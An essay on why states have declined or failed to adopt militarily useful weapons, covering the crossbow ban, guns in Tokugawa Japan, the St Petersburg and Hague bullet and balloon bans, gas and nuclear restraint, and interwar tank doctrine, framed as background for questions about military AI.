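# Militarily useful technologies that states declined or failed to adopt, and what they imply for military AI

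## What counts as a declined weapon, and five explanations for it

Armed forces usually adopt weapons that promise an advantage in war, but states have gone without some they could have had, such as radioactive "death dust" and blinding lasers. The general term for this is non-adoption, which covers methods of fighting as well as weapons. Historians and political scientists study these cases to learn why a state would forgo military power. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently used them to judge whether armed forces might hold back from some military uses of AI.

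The term "declined weapon" covers very different outcomes. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used such lasers much in war. They did it through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that works by consensus and adds its rules as protocols. Before the First World War, inventors offered European armies designs for armoured vehicles on tracks. Armies with the industry to build them did not pursue the designs, but no minister or general had rejected tanks on moral grounds.

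A state declines a weapon when it considers the weapon and refuses it, either alone or by treaty. The reason need not be moral. For example, a minister who cancels a missile because a cheaper one does the same job has declined it. A state fails to adopt a weapon when it ignores, underrates or misuses it without deciding against having it. Governments can choose to repeat a refusal, but an oversight lasts only until someone, possibly an enemy in war, notices it.

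The legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes a similar distinction between delay and deliberate abandonment in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). His delays include the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733 after people had been weaving for five thousand years, and mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. His cases of abandonment include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. The distinction is not always clear. Maas puts Japan's long restriction of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns among the delays, though he describes it as a government ban, which would make it a refusal.

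AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower category in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers only cases in which an actor might have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. This excludes weapons that an army dropped as useless and weapons it stockpiled but did not use for fear of retaliation.

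### Where a weapon can stop

A weapon can stop at any stage, from the idea through research, testing, production and deployment to use in war. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, never got past the design stage. In Project Westford, the United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to secure its radio communications, then abandoned the scheme. In the First World War, Germany issued a bayonet with a saw-toothed back but withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing any German they caught with one.

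Treaties also act at different stages, as *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) explains. Non-proliferation agreements try to keep states from getting the underlying technology. Bans like the one on land mines don't restrict the technology but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties permit production but cap the number of weapons, and other agreements govern only what troops may do in war.

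The stage at which states refuse a weapon affects how hard it is to refuse. Under a pre-emptive ban, a legal prohibition made before a weapon has seen much use in war, no one has to give up something their forces depend on, and the weapon has few advocates inside the military bureaucracy. But Scharre and Lamberth point out that nobody yet knows what the weapon is worth, and that alone may make governments want to keep their options open. Governments may also guess wrong about how the technology will develop. Delegates at The Hague in 1899, for example, banned projectiles filled with gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters.

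Much of the best evidence on motives concerns the last stage, where states own a weapon and do not use it. That evidence may not apply to earlier stages, such as the decision to build a weapon. The United States built thousands of nuclear weapons in the decades after 1945 without using another one in war, so whatever restrained it from using them did not stop it from building them.

### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

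All five explanations predict the same visible result, a weapon that stays out of use or out of the arsenal. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, Tannenwald (1999) calls the causes of such "nonevents" notoriously difficult to pin down. She therefore asks what evidence each explanation predicts in the records of the decision.

The simplest explanation is low military utility, meaning that the weapon offered too little advantage over the alternatives available at the time. Often a substitute did the same job more cheaply, reliably or safely. The military historian Bret Devereaux takes this view of poison gas in ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020). He writes that armies gave up gas, as they gave up bombing from Zeppelins, because it does not work within modern tactical systems. If he is right, military records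 should show staffs comparing gas with other weapons and judging it worse, and officers with no moral objection to gas should have reached the same judgment.

Some officers thought the declined weapons would be useful. During the Second World War, Brigadier General Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses" on the Japanese-held islands, as the political scientist Richard Price notes in the American Legion's *The World's Red Line*. The refusal to use gas despite this favourable assessment suggests that low utility is not the whole explanation. Tannenwald describes a similar case from the Korean War, when some of President Truman's advisers considered bombing a large dam on the Yalu River. The air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, flew over the dam and dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on it. The bomb left only a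 small scar, and Vandenberg reported that only nuclear weapons would work. Yet judgements of utility did play a part in the wider decision, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff also thought that Korea held few useful targets and that the nuclear stockpile was too small to use in Asia.

Resistance inside the armed forces can leave similar records, since opponents of a new weapon also write that it does not work. The historian Elting Morison (1950) reconstructed a case that shows the difference. Until 1898, a naval gunner set his gun for the range and waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target. That year a British captain, Percy Scott, changed the gearing so that the gunner could hold the gun on the target throughout the roll, and remounted the telescope sight so that it no longer recoiled into the gunner's eye. William Sims, a junior American officer, learned this "continuous-aim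 firing" from Scott in 1900 and sent Washington thirteen reports full of firing records.

The navy's bureaus filed the reports without answering them. Sims then sent copies round the fleet. The Bureau of Ordnance replied that the method was impossible, because in its experiment five men could not work the gear fast enough to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. The bureau had run the experiment on land, where the gunners lacked the help of a ship's motion. Officials later called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence. He got his way only by writing to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in 1902 as inspector of target practice. In 1899 five ships, each firing for five minutes at a hulk 1,600 yards away, had hit its sails twice. Six years later one gunner made fifteen hits in a minute at the same range.

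Morison finds three motives among the opponents: honest disbelief, attachment to equipment they identified with, and defence of a naval society that better gunnery would upset. Honest disbelief belongs under low utility. The signs of resistance are a test the new weapon could hardly have passed, objectors with a stake in the old equipment, and a change that came only when an outsider forced it. Legro (1996) extends the idea beyond equipment in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, arguing that the organisational cultures of bureaucracies shape what a state wants. He tests this on decisions about the use of force in war, where most scholars would least expect culture to matter.

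A state may also want a weapon but lack what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity, the money and organisational flexibility needed to take up an innovation. This can happen without anyone objecting to the weapon. The records should show officers asking for it and treasuries refusing, or units receiving it and making little of it, while richer or more flexible states go ahead with the same knowledge. Comparing countries is therefore the best test. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, the navies of the United States, Japan and Britain had similar opportunities in aviation between the world wars. Britain had an early lead but faltered because the Royal Navy did not adapt its command structure or its doctrine, the settled teaching on how to fight and use weapons together. A lack of technology therefore cannot explain Britain's failure, but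 it remains unclear whether the Royal Navy was unable to change or some of its officers were unwilling.

Reciprocity means that a state holds back because its enemy can answer in kind, and for as long as the enemy also holds back. It makes the most specific prediction of the five explanations, that restraint should end where the enemy cannot retaliate in kind. Germany fits this prediction, since it killed on a large scale with gas in the Second World War but never used gas against powers that could retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armed forces in the heat of war.

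Other cases fit the reciprocity explanation badly. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in the ten or so years after 1945, when it had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage, or later against North Vietnam and Iraq, which had none. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982. Defenders of the explanation can reply that a nuclear-armed ally might have retaliated, or that the first user would have set a precedent for others. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald 1996) raises a harder objection. An enemy could also answer firebombing or submarine attacks on civilian shipping in kind, but fear of that stopped neither. Something must already have set gas apart for the fear of a gas reply to matter more.

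Their explanation is a norm, a shared standard of what is acceptable. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. Tannenwald looks for two kinds of evidence in the files. Officials may say that breaking the norm would hurt the state because it would offend people who believe in it, or they may say that the act is simply wrong, whatever the consequences. She also looks at who has to justify their position. In 1945 it was the few officials who doubted the atomic bomb, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons" of modern war. By November 1950 a State Department officer was warning that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that using it would damage the United States even if the military results were identical to those of conventional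 bombs.

Sceptics discount such statements because leaders like to give noble reasons for convenient choices. Tannenwald answers that even officials who resented the taboo and wanted to end it believed that it constrained them, and they had no reason to exaggerate its influence. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013), a survey experiment, found that the American public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judges them mostly by their military usefulness. That weakens the claim that voters share a taboo, but it bears less directly on what Truman's advisers thought, for which the documents are better evidence.

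A treaty alone is poor evidence of a norm. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept to informal understandings, and Scharre and Lamberth find that legal status has little or no bearing on whether restraint holds. The evidence that counts is whether decision-makers cited the rule when it was inconvenient.

These causes also reinforce one another. Price and Tannenwald report that historians of the Second World War largely agree on three things that kept gas off the battlefield: threats of retaliation, abhorrence backed by public opinion and the law, and armies that were not ready to use it. But the armies were unready partly because of the abhorrence. In *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, an interview on the history programme BackStory, Price explains that President Roosevelt had said the United States was not supposed to use gas, so requests for money failed, which left officers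 feeling worse equipped than the enemy and reluctant to start. The Germans reasoned the same way about themselves. A historian who read only the last memorandum in this sequence would attribute the outcome to poor preparation or fear and miss the norm that began it.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Hindsight distorts how we read these records, in both directions. A rejected weapon can look worse than it did at the time. Price observes in his American Legion article that new weapons have faults, and that armies normally refine them until they find a place for them among the other arms. Refusal cuts that process short, so a weapon may be of little use today because armies refused it decades ago. According to Maas, people then mistakenly assume that the technology was never viable, that the state knew it, and that the state would have raced for it given any chance.

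A rejected weapon can also look better in hindsight than it did at the time. Continuous-aim firing seems an obvious gain now, but the men in the Washington bureaus had just won the Spanish-American War with the old method, and the victory seemed to show that it worked. Only 121 of the 9,500 shots in that war had hit. Also, Sims is famous because he was right, and junior officers who pushed bad ideas on the navy just as hard are presumably less well remembered.

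A second difficulty is that weapons nobody built are less well remembered than new weapons and broken treaties. Maas warns on Verfassungsblog that his survey may undercount cases, since some decisions left no clear record and some technologies have vanished so completely that nobody now suspects they were ever considered. His working list later held about 160 candidates, many of which, he writes, need much further analysis. AI Impacts' list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, covers weapons less thoroughly. By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases, none of them a weapon: geoengineering, nuclear power, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It listed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and land mines on a single line among the cases it had not yet examined. Research on AI has the same gap. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of AI systems that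 developers abandoned or never began, notes that such systems often never reach deployment and so get little attention from researchers.

Lists can also err the other way, because a researcher collecting examples of restraint will pick up weapons that were merely bad. Nobody has a full list of the weapons that states seriously considered, so nobody can work out a base rate, meaning how often states have refused weapons in comparable past cases. Scharre and Lamberth write that arms control is the exception rather than the rule, but they are judging restraint between states and do not count projects that one ministry quietly cancelled.

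### Three questions for each case

Only the military utility that decision-makers saw in a weapon at the time could have influenced their decision. Their assessments, and the tests they ran or skipped, show how useful they thought it was.

Naming "the United States" or "the navy" as the decision-maker usually hides internal disagreement. In Korea, field commanders and weapons specialists in the Pentagon showed more interest in atomic options than the Joint Chiefs did, and the president made the final decision. In Sims's case, the bureau that judged the new gunnery was also responsible for the old equipment.

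When a state's restraint ends after conditions change, the change shows what had sustained it. The enemy may lose the power to retaliate, the treasury may find the money, engineers may fix the fault that made the first design fail, or a war may begin to go badly. Sometimes governments say in advance what would end their restraint. Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas came into force for them, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if another nation broke it.

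## Early bans: crossbows, guns in Japan, bullets and balloons

The medieval church banned the crossbow, but the ban had little effect on armies. Japan never gave up its guns, despite the story that it put them away and returned to the sword for more than two centuries. People who argue that states can give up useful weapons often begin with these two cases, but the first modern treaties against particular weapons, which date from 1868 and 1899, are better evidence.

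### The crossbow

A soldier needed little training to use a crossbow, and by the eleventh century its bolt could pierce the armour of the best-equipped knight. In 1139 Pope Innocent II's Second Lateran Council forbade, under penalty of excommunication, the use against Christians of the "deadly and God-detested art of slingers and archers". This wording, from Medieval Sourcebook's *The Canons of the Second Lateran Council*, does not mention crossbows, though other translators write "crossbowmen and archers". H. J. Schroeder, who made this translation, thought the canon was aimed at a kind of tournament where men shot for wagers, which an earlier pope had condemned in 1097.

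In the Polish study *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, Marek interprets the ban as prohibiting bows and crossbows in war between Christians. But church lawyers held that it did not apply in a just war, and most rulers considered their own wars just. Marek concludes that the council mainly wanted to limit war itself. Its other canons fit that reading, since they ordered fighting to stop every week from Wednesday evening to Monday morning and protected merchants, peasants and farm animals at all times.

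Armies kept using crossbows despite the ban. From the late twelfth century to the fourteenth, the crossbow was the main hand-held missile weapon in most of western Europe. Castle owners required their tenants to own one, and some cities made ownership a condition of citizenship. The legal scholar Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, calls the ban largely a legislative failure and says gunpowder ended the crossbow's use. He thinks the crossbow's opponents feared it because it let low-born conscripts kill mounted nobles.

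England came closer to declining the crossbow. For centuries its laws forbade subjects to own one, because lawmakers wanted ordinary men to keep up their skill with the longbow, a substitute England already had and trusted. The laws were not based on moral objections to the crossbow.

### Guns in Japan

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years, and by the time Japan invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30 per cent of its forces. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who came to power in 1603 after a century of civil war, then governed a country almost entirely at peace until the 1860s.

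In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free, partly because guns threatened the honour and status of the samurai, the warrior class. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind, but he conceded that Japan was "no exact analogy", as a reviewer in the magazine Rain noted. Gun control campaigners cited the story as a success, while their opponents cited it as a product of dictatorship. Watts repeats the story, writing that Japan's emperor took control of all firearms to destroy them.

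Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s, but few of them write in English. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out their findings. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi's "sword hunt" order of 1588 listed firearms among the weapons that peasants had to surrender, but its second article mentioned only swords, and officials used the order mainly to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Peasants kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, four years after Perrin's turning point. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's samurai had 200.

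The Japanese kept their guns but limited shooting at one another. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to annihilate any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also observed an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Protesting peasants fired their guns as signals, and lords feared that shooting protesters would destroy their right to rule. Enomoto finds that the lords' restraint did not come from a belief that guns were dishonourable. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes how guns became both farm tools and symbols of rank. Schools of marksmanship produced more than 200 scrolls on the art, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo.

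Perrin was right that gun-making declined. The shogunate restricted production and required gunsmiths to get its approval before selling anything. Smiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653. By about 1700 their yearly output had dropped to some 500 by one count and to under 50 by another. Gun design also stopped advancing. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, which fires without a burning cord, by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks never replaced matchlocks.

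Historians disagree about the cause. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) supports Perrin by quoting Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended manufacture and that peace had not made guns irrelevant. Policy and peace are compatible explanations. The shoguns wanted to keep guns from lords who might rebel, and they could let the technology stagnate because no foreign army was challenging them. When Western ships became a threat in the nineteenth century, Japanese writers called for modern weapons and the weakened shogunate had to let the lords rearm. Japan is therefore a case of a government that controlled its rivals' weapons and neglected to improve its own while it had no serious enemy, rather than of a society renouncing a weapon on principle.

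### Exploding and expanding bullets

In 1863 Russian engineers developed a small exploding bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had modified it to explode on hitting a human body. Tsar Alexander II invited other governments to a conference, which produced the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The parties agreed not to use any projectile under 400 grams that exploded or carried inflammable material in wars among themselves. Nineteen states joined, most of them European. They reasoned that an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so a charge that bursts inside him only adds to his suffering.

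The bullets were useful for destroying wagons and for finding the range in mountains, where a visible burst showed where a shot had landed. But the 400-gram limit did not cover artillery shells, and ordinary bullets could still disable a man, so armies gave up little. Russia may also have had selfish reasons. Some writers suspect that it feared an arms race it could not afford. The legal scholar Frits Kalshoven wrote in 1973 that he could find no selfish motive behind the proposal, but by 1985 he had decided that Russia was worried about its own soldiers. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for a small army, insisted on the clause that limited the declaration to wars between the parties, leaving it free to use exploding bullets in its colonies.

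The declaration did not cover bullets that expand without exploding. In the 1890s British troops in the colonies complained that their new small-calibre rifle left wounds too slight to stop an attacker. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, responded with a bullet whose soft lead core flattened inside the body and made a much larger wound. When members of Parliament questioned its legality in 1898, the government answered that the bullet did not explode.

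Other governments took up the matter at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, said that in a war between "civilised" nations a wounded soldier would stop and wait for help. "A savage", he claimed, would keep advancing after two or three hits and cut off your head before anyone could explain the conference's decisions to him. The American delegates sided with Britain and predicted that armies would return to larger bullets. The president of the commission handling the question pointed out that the proposed wording resembled the 1868 declaration, which Britain had approved. The majority adopted the ban, which again applied only to wars among the parties and would lapse if an outsider joined.

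British commentators complained that their rivals wanted to take away a useful British weapon, and some delegations did favour the ban because they expected it to affect mainly Britain. Britain nevertheless accepted the ban in 1907, although some of its officers still wanted the bullet. Watts thinks this was probably because the ban applied only to wars among the parties, while Britain's objections concerned colonial fighting. But the text that Britain opposed in 1899 already contained that limit, so the limit made the ban easier to accept but doesn't explain why the government changed its mind. Worry about Britain's reputation explains the timing better, and by Tannenwald's test it is evidence of a norm.

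The ban on expanding bullets has lasted. According to Watts, lawyers widely agree that their general use in war violates customary international law, which binds states through long practice even without a treaty. That includes the United States, which never joined the 1899 declaration. He considers the legal position of exploding bullets much less certain.

### Bombing from balloons

Captain Alfred Mahan, an American delegate to the 1899 Hague conference, said that people had always called new weapons barbarous and had always adopted them in the end. The conference's ban on expanding bullets is evidence against his claim, but its rule on balloons supports it. The delegates prohibited, for five years, dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. Balloons drifted with the wind and could not hit a chosen target, and the delegates set a time limit because they expected steerable airships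 to be more accurate soon.

France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Austria-Hungary all ratified the ban. The lawyer Arthur Kuhn, writing in 1910, thought they were willing to do so because little progress had been made with aircraft as weapons. At the Second Hague Conference in 1907, France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing the ban, which Kuhn attributed mainly to the advances each had made in aeronautics. Most states did not ratify the renewal. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

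While the balloon ban was in force, it required almost nothing of the states that had signed it, so their compliance is poor evidence of restraint. Its main backers withdrew their support when the weapon began to work, even though the moral objection to bombing was genuine. During the First World War, for example, Lord Derby answered a proposal to bomb German cities by saying that defeat with honour would be better than victory by such methods.

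Britain moved in the opposite direction. In 1899 it refused to ratify the ban. Lord Wolseley, a senior British soldier, was then urging the forces to try dropping bombs from balloons, arguing that better weapons could make up for smaller numbers. By 1907 Britain wanted to extend the ban, and at the League of Nations disarmament conference of the early 1930s it was still leading efforts to prohibit bombing.

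The most likely reason is that Britain's security depended on the Royal Navy being the strongest fleet in the world, and aircraft could fly over a fleet. British leaders did not yet see their full usefulness to a navy, so they expected to lose more from aircraft than they gained.

Military utility usually makes a weapon harder to ban, because states want to keep what works. But Britain's change of position shows that a state that benefits from the existing order may support banning a useful weapon if it expects the weapon to help its rivals. Scharre and Lamberth find the same motive in rulers who tried to control crossbows and early firearms. Such support is little evidence of moral objection, and it is seldom enough to secure a ban. The Tokugawa shoguns could order gunsmiths to stop selling to their rivals, but Britain needed the consent of the governments that expected to gain from bombing.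 Britain's rivals had likewise been happy to ban a bullet that chiefly Britain valued.

### What a failed ban leaves behind

Defenders of early regulation reply that a ban should be judged both by whether it worked at the time and by whether later lawmakers built on it. The balloon ban did better on the second test. In 1907 the Hague delegates dropped the specific ban but wrote a broader rule into the convention on land warfare, forbidding attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France felt obliged to justify the raid by saying that the factories made poison gas. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians. Governments never adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as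 customary law when it judged the atomic bombings in 1963. In 1977 states finally agreed on treaty rules for air attacks on targets on land.

The 1868 declaration did not cover expanding bullets, and any early ban risks a wrong guess of this kind. Defenders of early bans answer that law can adapt, and that the declaration later helped bring those bullets under control. They make the same argument about the 1899 declaration on gas, which states later strengthened, and about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. They argue that failure to agree a ban now does not rule out controls later.

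The rules on bullets support this argument better than the rules on bombing do. In 1899 delegates used the 1868 text against Britain, which gave way eight years later. The early rules on bombing came seventy years and two world wars before the treaty of 1977. The destruction of cities would have given governments a strong reason to act even if no one had banned dropping bombs from balloons, and the early rules did not protect the people in those cities.

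## Armies and the tank, 1911 to 1940

Before the First World War, armies turned down the first tank designs because officers saw no use for them. Officers changed their minds during the war, and by 1940 every large army owned tanks, but few had worked out how to fight with them. France had more tanks than Germany in May 1940 but lost the campaign in six weeks.

### The designs of 1911 and 1912

In 1911 Gunther Burstyn, a railway officer in the Austro-Hungarian army, designed an armoured vehicle that ran on tracks and carried a small gun in a rotating turret. Hinged arms with rollers at the front and rear were meant to help it cross trenches. He offered it to his own army and to Germany, and both refused. Austria-Forum's *Panzerwagen*, an encyclopedia entry, dates the Austrian refusal to 1912, while Papers Past's *War Secret*, a 1933 newspaper report, dates it to December 1911. According to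 the Heeresgeschichtliches Museum's *The Burstyn Tank*, the authorities saw the idea as a technical toy.

Lancelot de Mole, an Australian draughtsman, sent sketches of a tracked armoured vehicle to the British War Office in 1912. The vehicle was designed to steer by bending its track into a curve, and to climb with either end so that it could back out of trouble. He left out the engine and guns because he thought specialists should choose them. In *The Design Was Not Passed On*, Wright (2008) recounts that the War Office returned some of the sketches in 1913 and commented that it was no longer experimenting with chain rails. The Australian War Memorial describes de Mole's as the earliest practical design offered to the War Office.

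These refusals did not come from a general dislike of machines. *Im Zeichen des „Tankdrachen“* (Fasse 2007), a German study of tanks and anti-tank defence on the Western Front, describes a steady stream of proposals from 1899 onward. A French captain, Levavasseur, designed a tracked vehicle with a 75-millimetre gun in 1903. Germany and Austria-Hungary tested armoured cars but rejected them because they could not leave the road. The German army was keen on motorised guns for shooting at balloons and aircraft, because these guns could work from a road. Tracks would have let vehicles cross rough ground, but British trials of tracked vehicles had found many faults.

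Officers also expected a war of rapid movement, in which a slow machine for crossing trenches had no obvious use. By 1933, according to the same newspaper report, some generals on the losing side thought they had lost their best chance of victory by turning Burstyn down. But in 1911 he had only a drawing, and continuous trench lines did not yet exist.

De Mole sent in his design again in 1915, probably in the summer. The British authorities had less excuse for neglecting it this time, because a secret committee was already working on tanks. The Munitions Inventions Office asked him for a working model and did not forward the plans. An official in South Australia objected that the vehicle might fall into a hole. De Mole had a model made and brought it to London in January 1918. One committee there recommended it, but the recommendation never reached the next committee. In 1919 a Royal Commission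 on inventions decided that his design was in some respects better than the tank Britain built. It gave him no award, because he could not show that his work had influenced the army's tank. The government paid his expenses, which Wright puts at £965 and Hansard's *War Invention Claims (Mr. de Mole)* at £987.

The commissioners wrote that the War Office had put the invention aside because "the occasion for its use had not then arisen". The Spectator (1919) replied that the misfortune was the nation's and asked why the War Office had kept no record. The criticism was fair. An army can reasonably refuse a weapon it does not need yet, but it must be able to find the design again when conditions change. It is less clear whether the design would have helped, since nobody built it at full size.

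### Building tanks in wartime

Trench warfare gave the tank a purpose within months of the outbreak of war. In October 1914 Ernest Swinton, a British officer who had watched tractors hauling heavy guns in France, proposed an armoured version. Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, was sceptical, but Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, pressed the idea on the prime minister. On 17 February 1915 the army tested a tractor pulling a trailer of sandbags to simulate the weight of armour, crew and guns. The trial went badly. Three days later Churchill set up a committee, and he paid for the work from the navy's budget. A year later the army ordered 150 tanks.

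British tanks first fought on the Somme on 15 September 1916. *Tanks and Tank Warfare* (Kennedy, 2016) reports that 31 of the 49 tanks Britain had sent to France crossed the German lines and that mechanical trouble stopped the others. The British command nevertheless ordered 1,000 more.

Britain built about 2,600 tanks by the end of the war, France built more, and Germany completed 20. The Tank Museum's *French First World War Tanks* gives 400 each for France's two early models, the Schneider and the Saint-Chamond. History of War's *Renault FT Light Tank (France)* reports that the French government had also accepted 3,177 of the light Renault FT by the Armistice. American factories had finished 64 copies of the Renault by then, but none reached the American army in France in time to fight.

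Germany reacted quickly to the tanks at the Somme. On 23 October 1916 General Erich Ludendorff asked the War Ministry to mass-produce tanks as quickly as possible. The historian Robin Schäfer writes in History Hit's *Predecessors of the Panzers* (2018) that the ministry knew nothing about what it had been asked to build. Its designers settled on the A7V, which shared a chassis with a cargo carrier. The nose hung too low for broken ground, and the armour overloaded the running gear. The A7V needed a crew of 18 and could travel only 24 kilometres before refuelling.

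In March 1917 the German office that allocated raw materials said it could supply the tanks, but warned that any further demand would cut the output of gunpowder, submarines and artillery fuses. Germany had just begun unrestricted submarine warfare and was preparing to defend its lines in the west. The high command judged the A7V tank inadequate and kept its existing priorities. Fasse defends this decision. He thinks Germany could have had more A7Vs in 1917 by giving the project top priority, but doubts that an army on the defensive, short of fuel and fit troops, could have done much with them.

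A German army study of 1941 disputed the shortage explanation, concluding that lack of raw materials had delayed tanks no more than other weapons. Germany also reversed its choice in the summer of 1918, after the Allies had attacked with hundreds of tanks. German field staffs demanded their own, and the high command promised better models, which it expected to have by the spring of 1919. In the meantime Germany relied on captured tanks, taking about 170 from the British and using some of them in action.

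Germany's refusal of the tank in 1917 was deliberate, unlike the prewar dismissal of Burstyn's drawings. The staff had seen the weapon work, estimated its cost, and preferred submarines and shells. Low military utility and the availability of substitute weapons explain this decision better than the popular story that the generals lacked foresight.

### The case for the sceptics

Tanks in the First World War were unreliable enough to justify doubts. *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918* (Blaber, 2015) reports that Britain had 430 tanks in action on 8 August 1918, the first day of the Battle of Amiens, and 38 in action three days later. A Mark V, the army's newest heavy tank, ran for about 200 miles before its driving parts wore out. Deliveries in July were a third of what the Ministry of Munitions had predicted in March, partly because the army had conscripted skilled workers. New tanks reached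 France without spare parts.

Childs (1996), in *British Tanks 1915-18, Manufacture & Employment*, argues that the generals supported the tank. The War Office pushed for every committee that brought the tank's makers and users together, and headquarters in France had ambitious plans for tanks once they became reliable. The longest quarrel was between the Tank Corps and the department that built its machines, over design and spare parts. Childs's evidence is strongest for the second half of the war. Kitchener doubted the tank in 1915 and Churchill used naval money to develop it, which shows that the army's early support needed outside help.

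Kennedy and Fasse both reject the claim, often made by later writers, that tanks won the First World War. That claim makes the doubters look worse than they were. The war had shown that tanks could crush barbed wire and help infantry into a trench. In 1918 it was still uncertain whether they could drive deep into enemy territory, and armies came to different conclusions over the next twenty years.

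### The United States, Britain and France between the wars

The United States left the war with a separate Tank Corps. Congress abolished it in the National Defense Act of 1920 and made all tank units part of the infantry, as General John Pershing, the wartime commander in France, had recommended. Infantry officers wanted tanks that would accompany foot soldiers. Dwight Eisenhower, then a young tank officer, wrote an article proposing a larger role for tanks. He later recalled that the chief of infantry told him to keep such ideas to himself or face a court martial.

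The law also kept tanks out of the cavalry, so when the army's chief of staff allowed the cavalry to mechanise in 1931, it called its tanks "combat cars". The army had little money for tanks. Between 1925 and 1939 it spent about $60,000 a year on developing them, roughly the price of one experimental vehicle.

In 1928 the American engineer J. Walter Christie built a tank with large wheels on long springs, which let it cross rough ground faster than any other tank. The US Army bought a few but found them unreliable and thinly armoured, and Christie quarrelled with its officials over changes. In 1930 he sold two to the Soviet Union, which shipped them as tractors, developed them into the BT series and built about 8,000 BT tanks. The T-34, the main Soviet tank of the Second World War, used the same suspension. Britain bought a Christie tank in 1936, after a British officer had seen the Soviet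 copies on manoeuvres, and based its fast tanks on it.

Britain had the most advanced ideas about tank warfare in the 1920s. In 1927 the army assembled the Experimental Mechanized Force on Salisbury Plain, combining a battalion of tanks with armoured cars, motorised machine-gunners, artillery and engineers. It outmanoeuvred larger forces of infantry and cavalry in exercises. Sir George Milne, the head of the army, ended the experiment after the 1928 season. The vehicles moved at such different speeds that they were hard to keep together, and officers in the older arms resented the attention the force received. Milne also wanted to spread motor vehicles across the whole army.

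The British army continued some work on tanks. In 1931 Brigadier Charles Broad directed a brigade of tanks by radio, and the army formed a permanent tank brigade a few years later. But Britain formed its first armoured division only in late 1937, two years after Germany, and the division was not yet in France when the Germans attacked in May 1940.

France placed its tanks under the infantry in 1920. Its doctrine, which officers called the methodical battle, came from the lessons of the heavy losses of 1914 to 1918. Artillery would bombard the enemy, then infantry and tanks would advance a fixed distance, usually a kilometre or two, and stop while the artillery prepared the next advance. Commanders controlled the fight from the rear, mostly by telephone. The army's 1936 manual kept the main ideas of the 1921 version.

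French tanks suited this doctrine. The Renault R35, the most common modern type, had thick armour, a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour and usually no radio. The high command and most politicians rejected the professional armoured force of 100,000 men that Colonel Charles de Gaulle proposed in a 1934 book. The cavalry built fast mechanised divisions from the mid-1930s, but the army did not form its first heavy armoured divisions until January 1940.

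### Germany and the Soviet Union

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have tanks. The army trained with dummy tanks mounted on cars, and from 1929 to 1933 it ran a secret tank school with the Soviet army at Kazan. It also kept a doctrine that called for quick attacks and left junior officers free to use their own judgement. When Germany rearmed, it set up three panzer divisions in October 1935. Each combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery, engineers and signals troops that could keep up with them. Heinz Guderian, the best-known advocate of these divisions, had worked with radio early in his career and insisted on radios in tanks.

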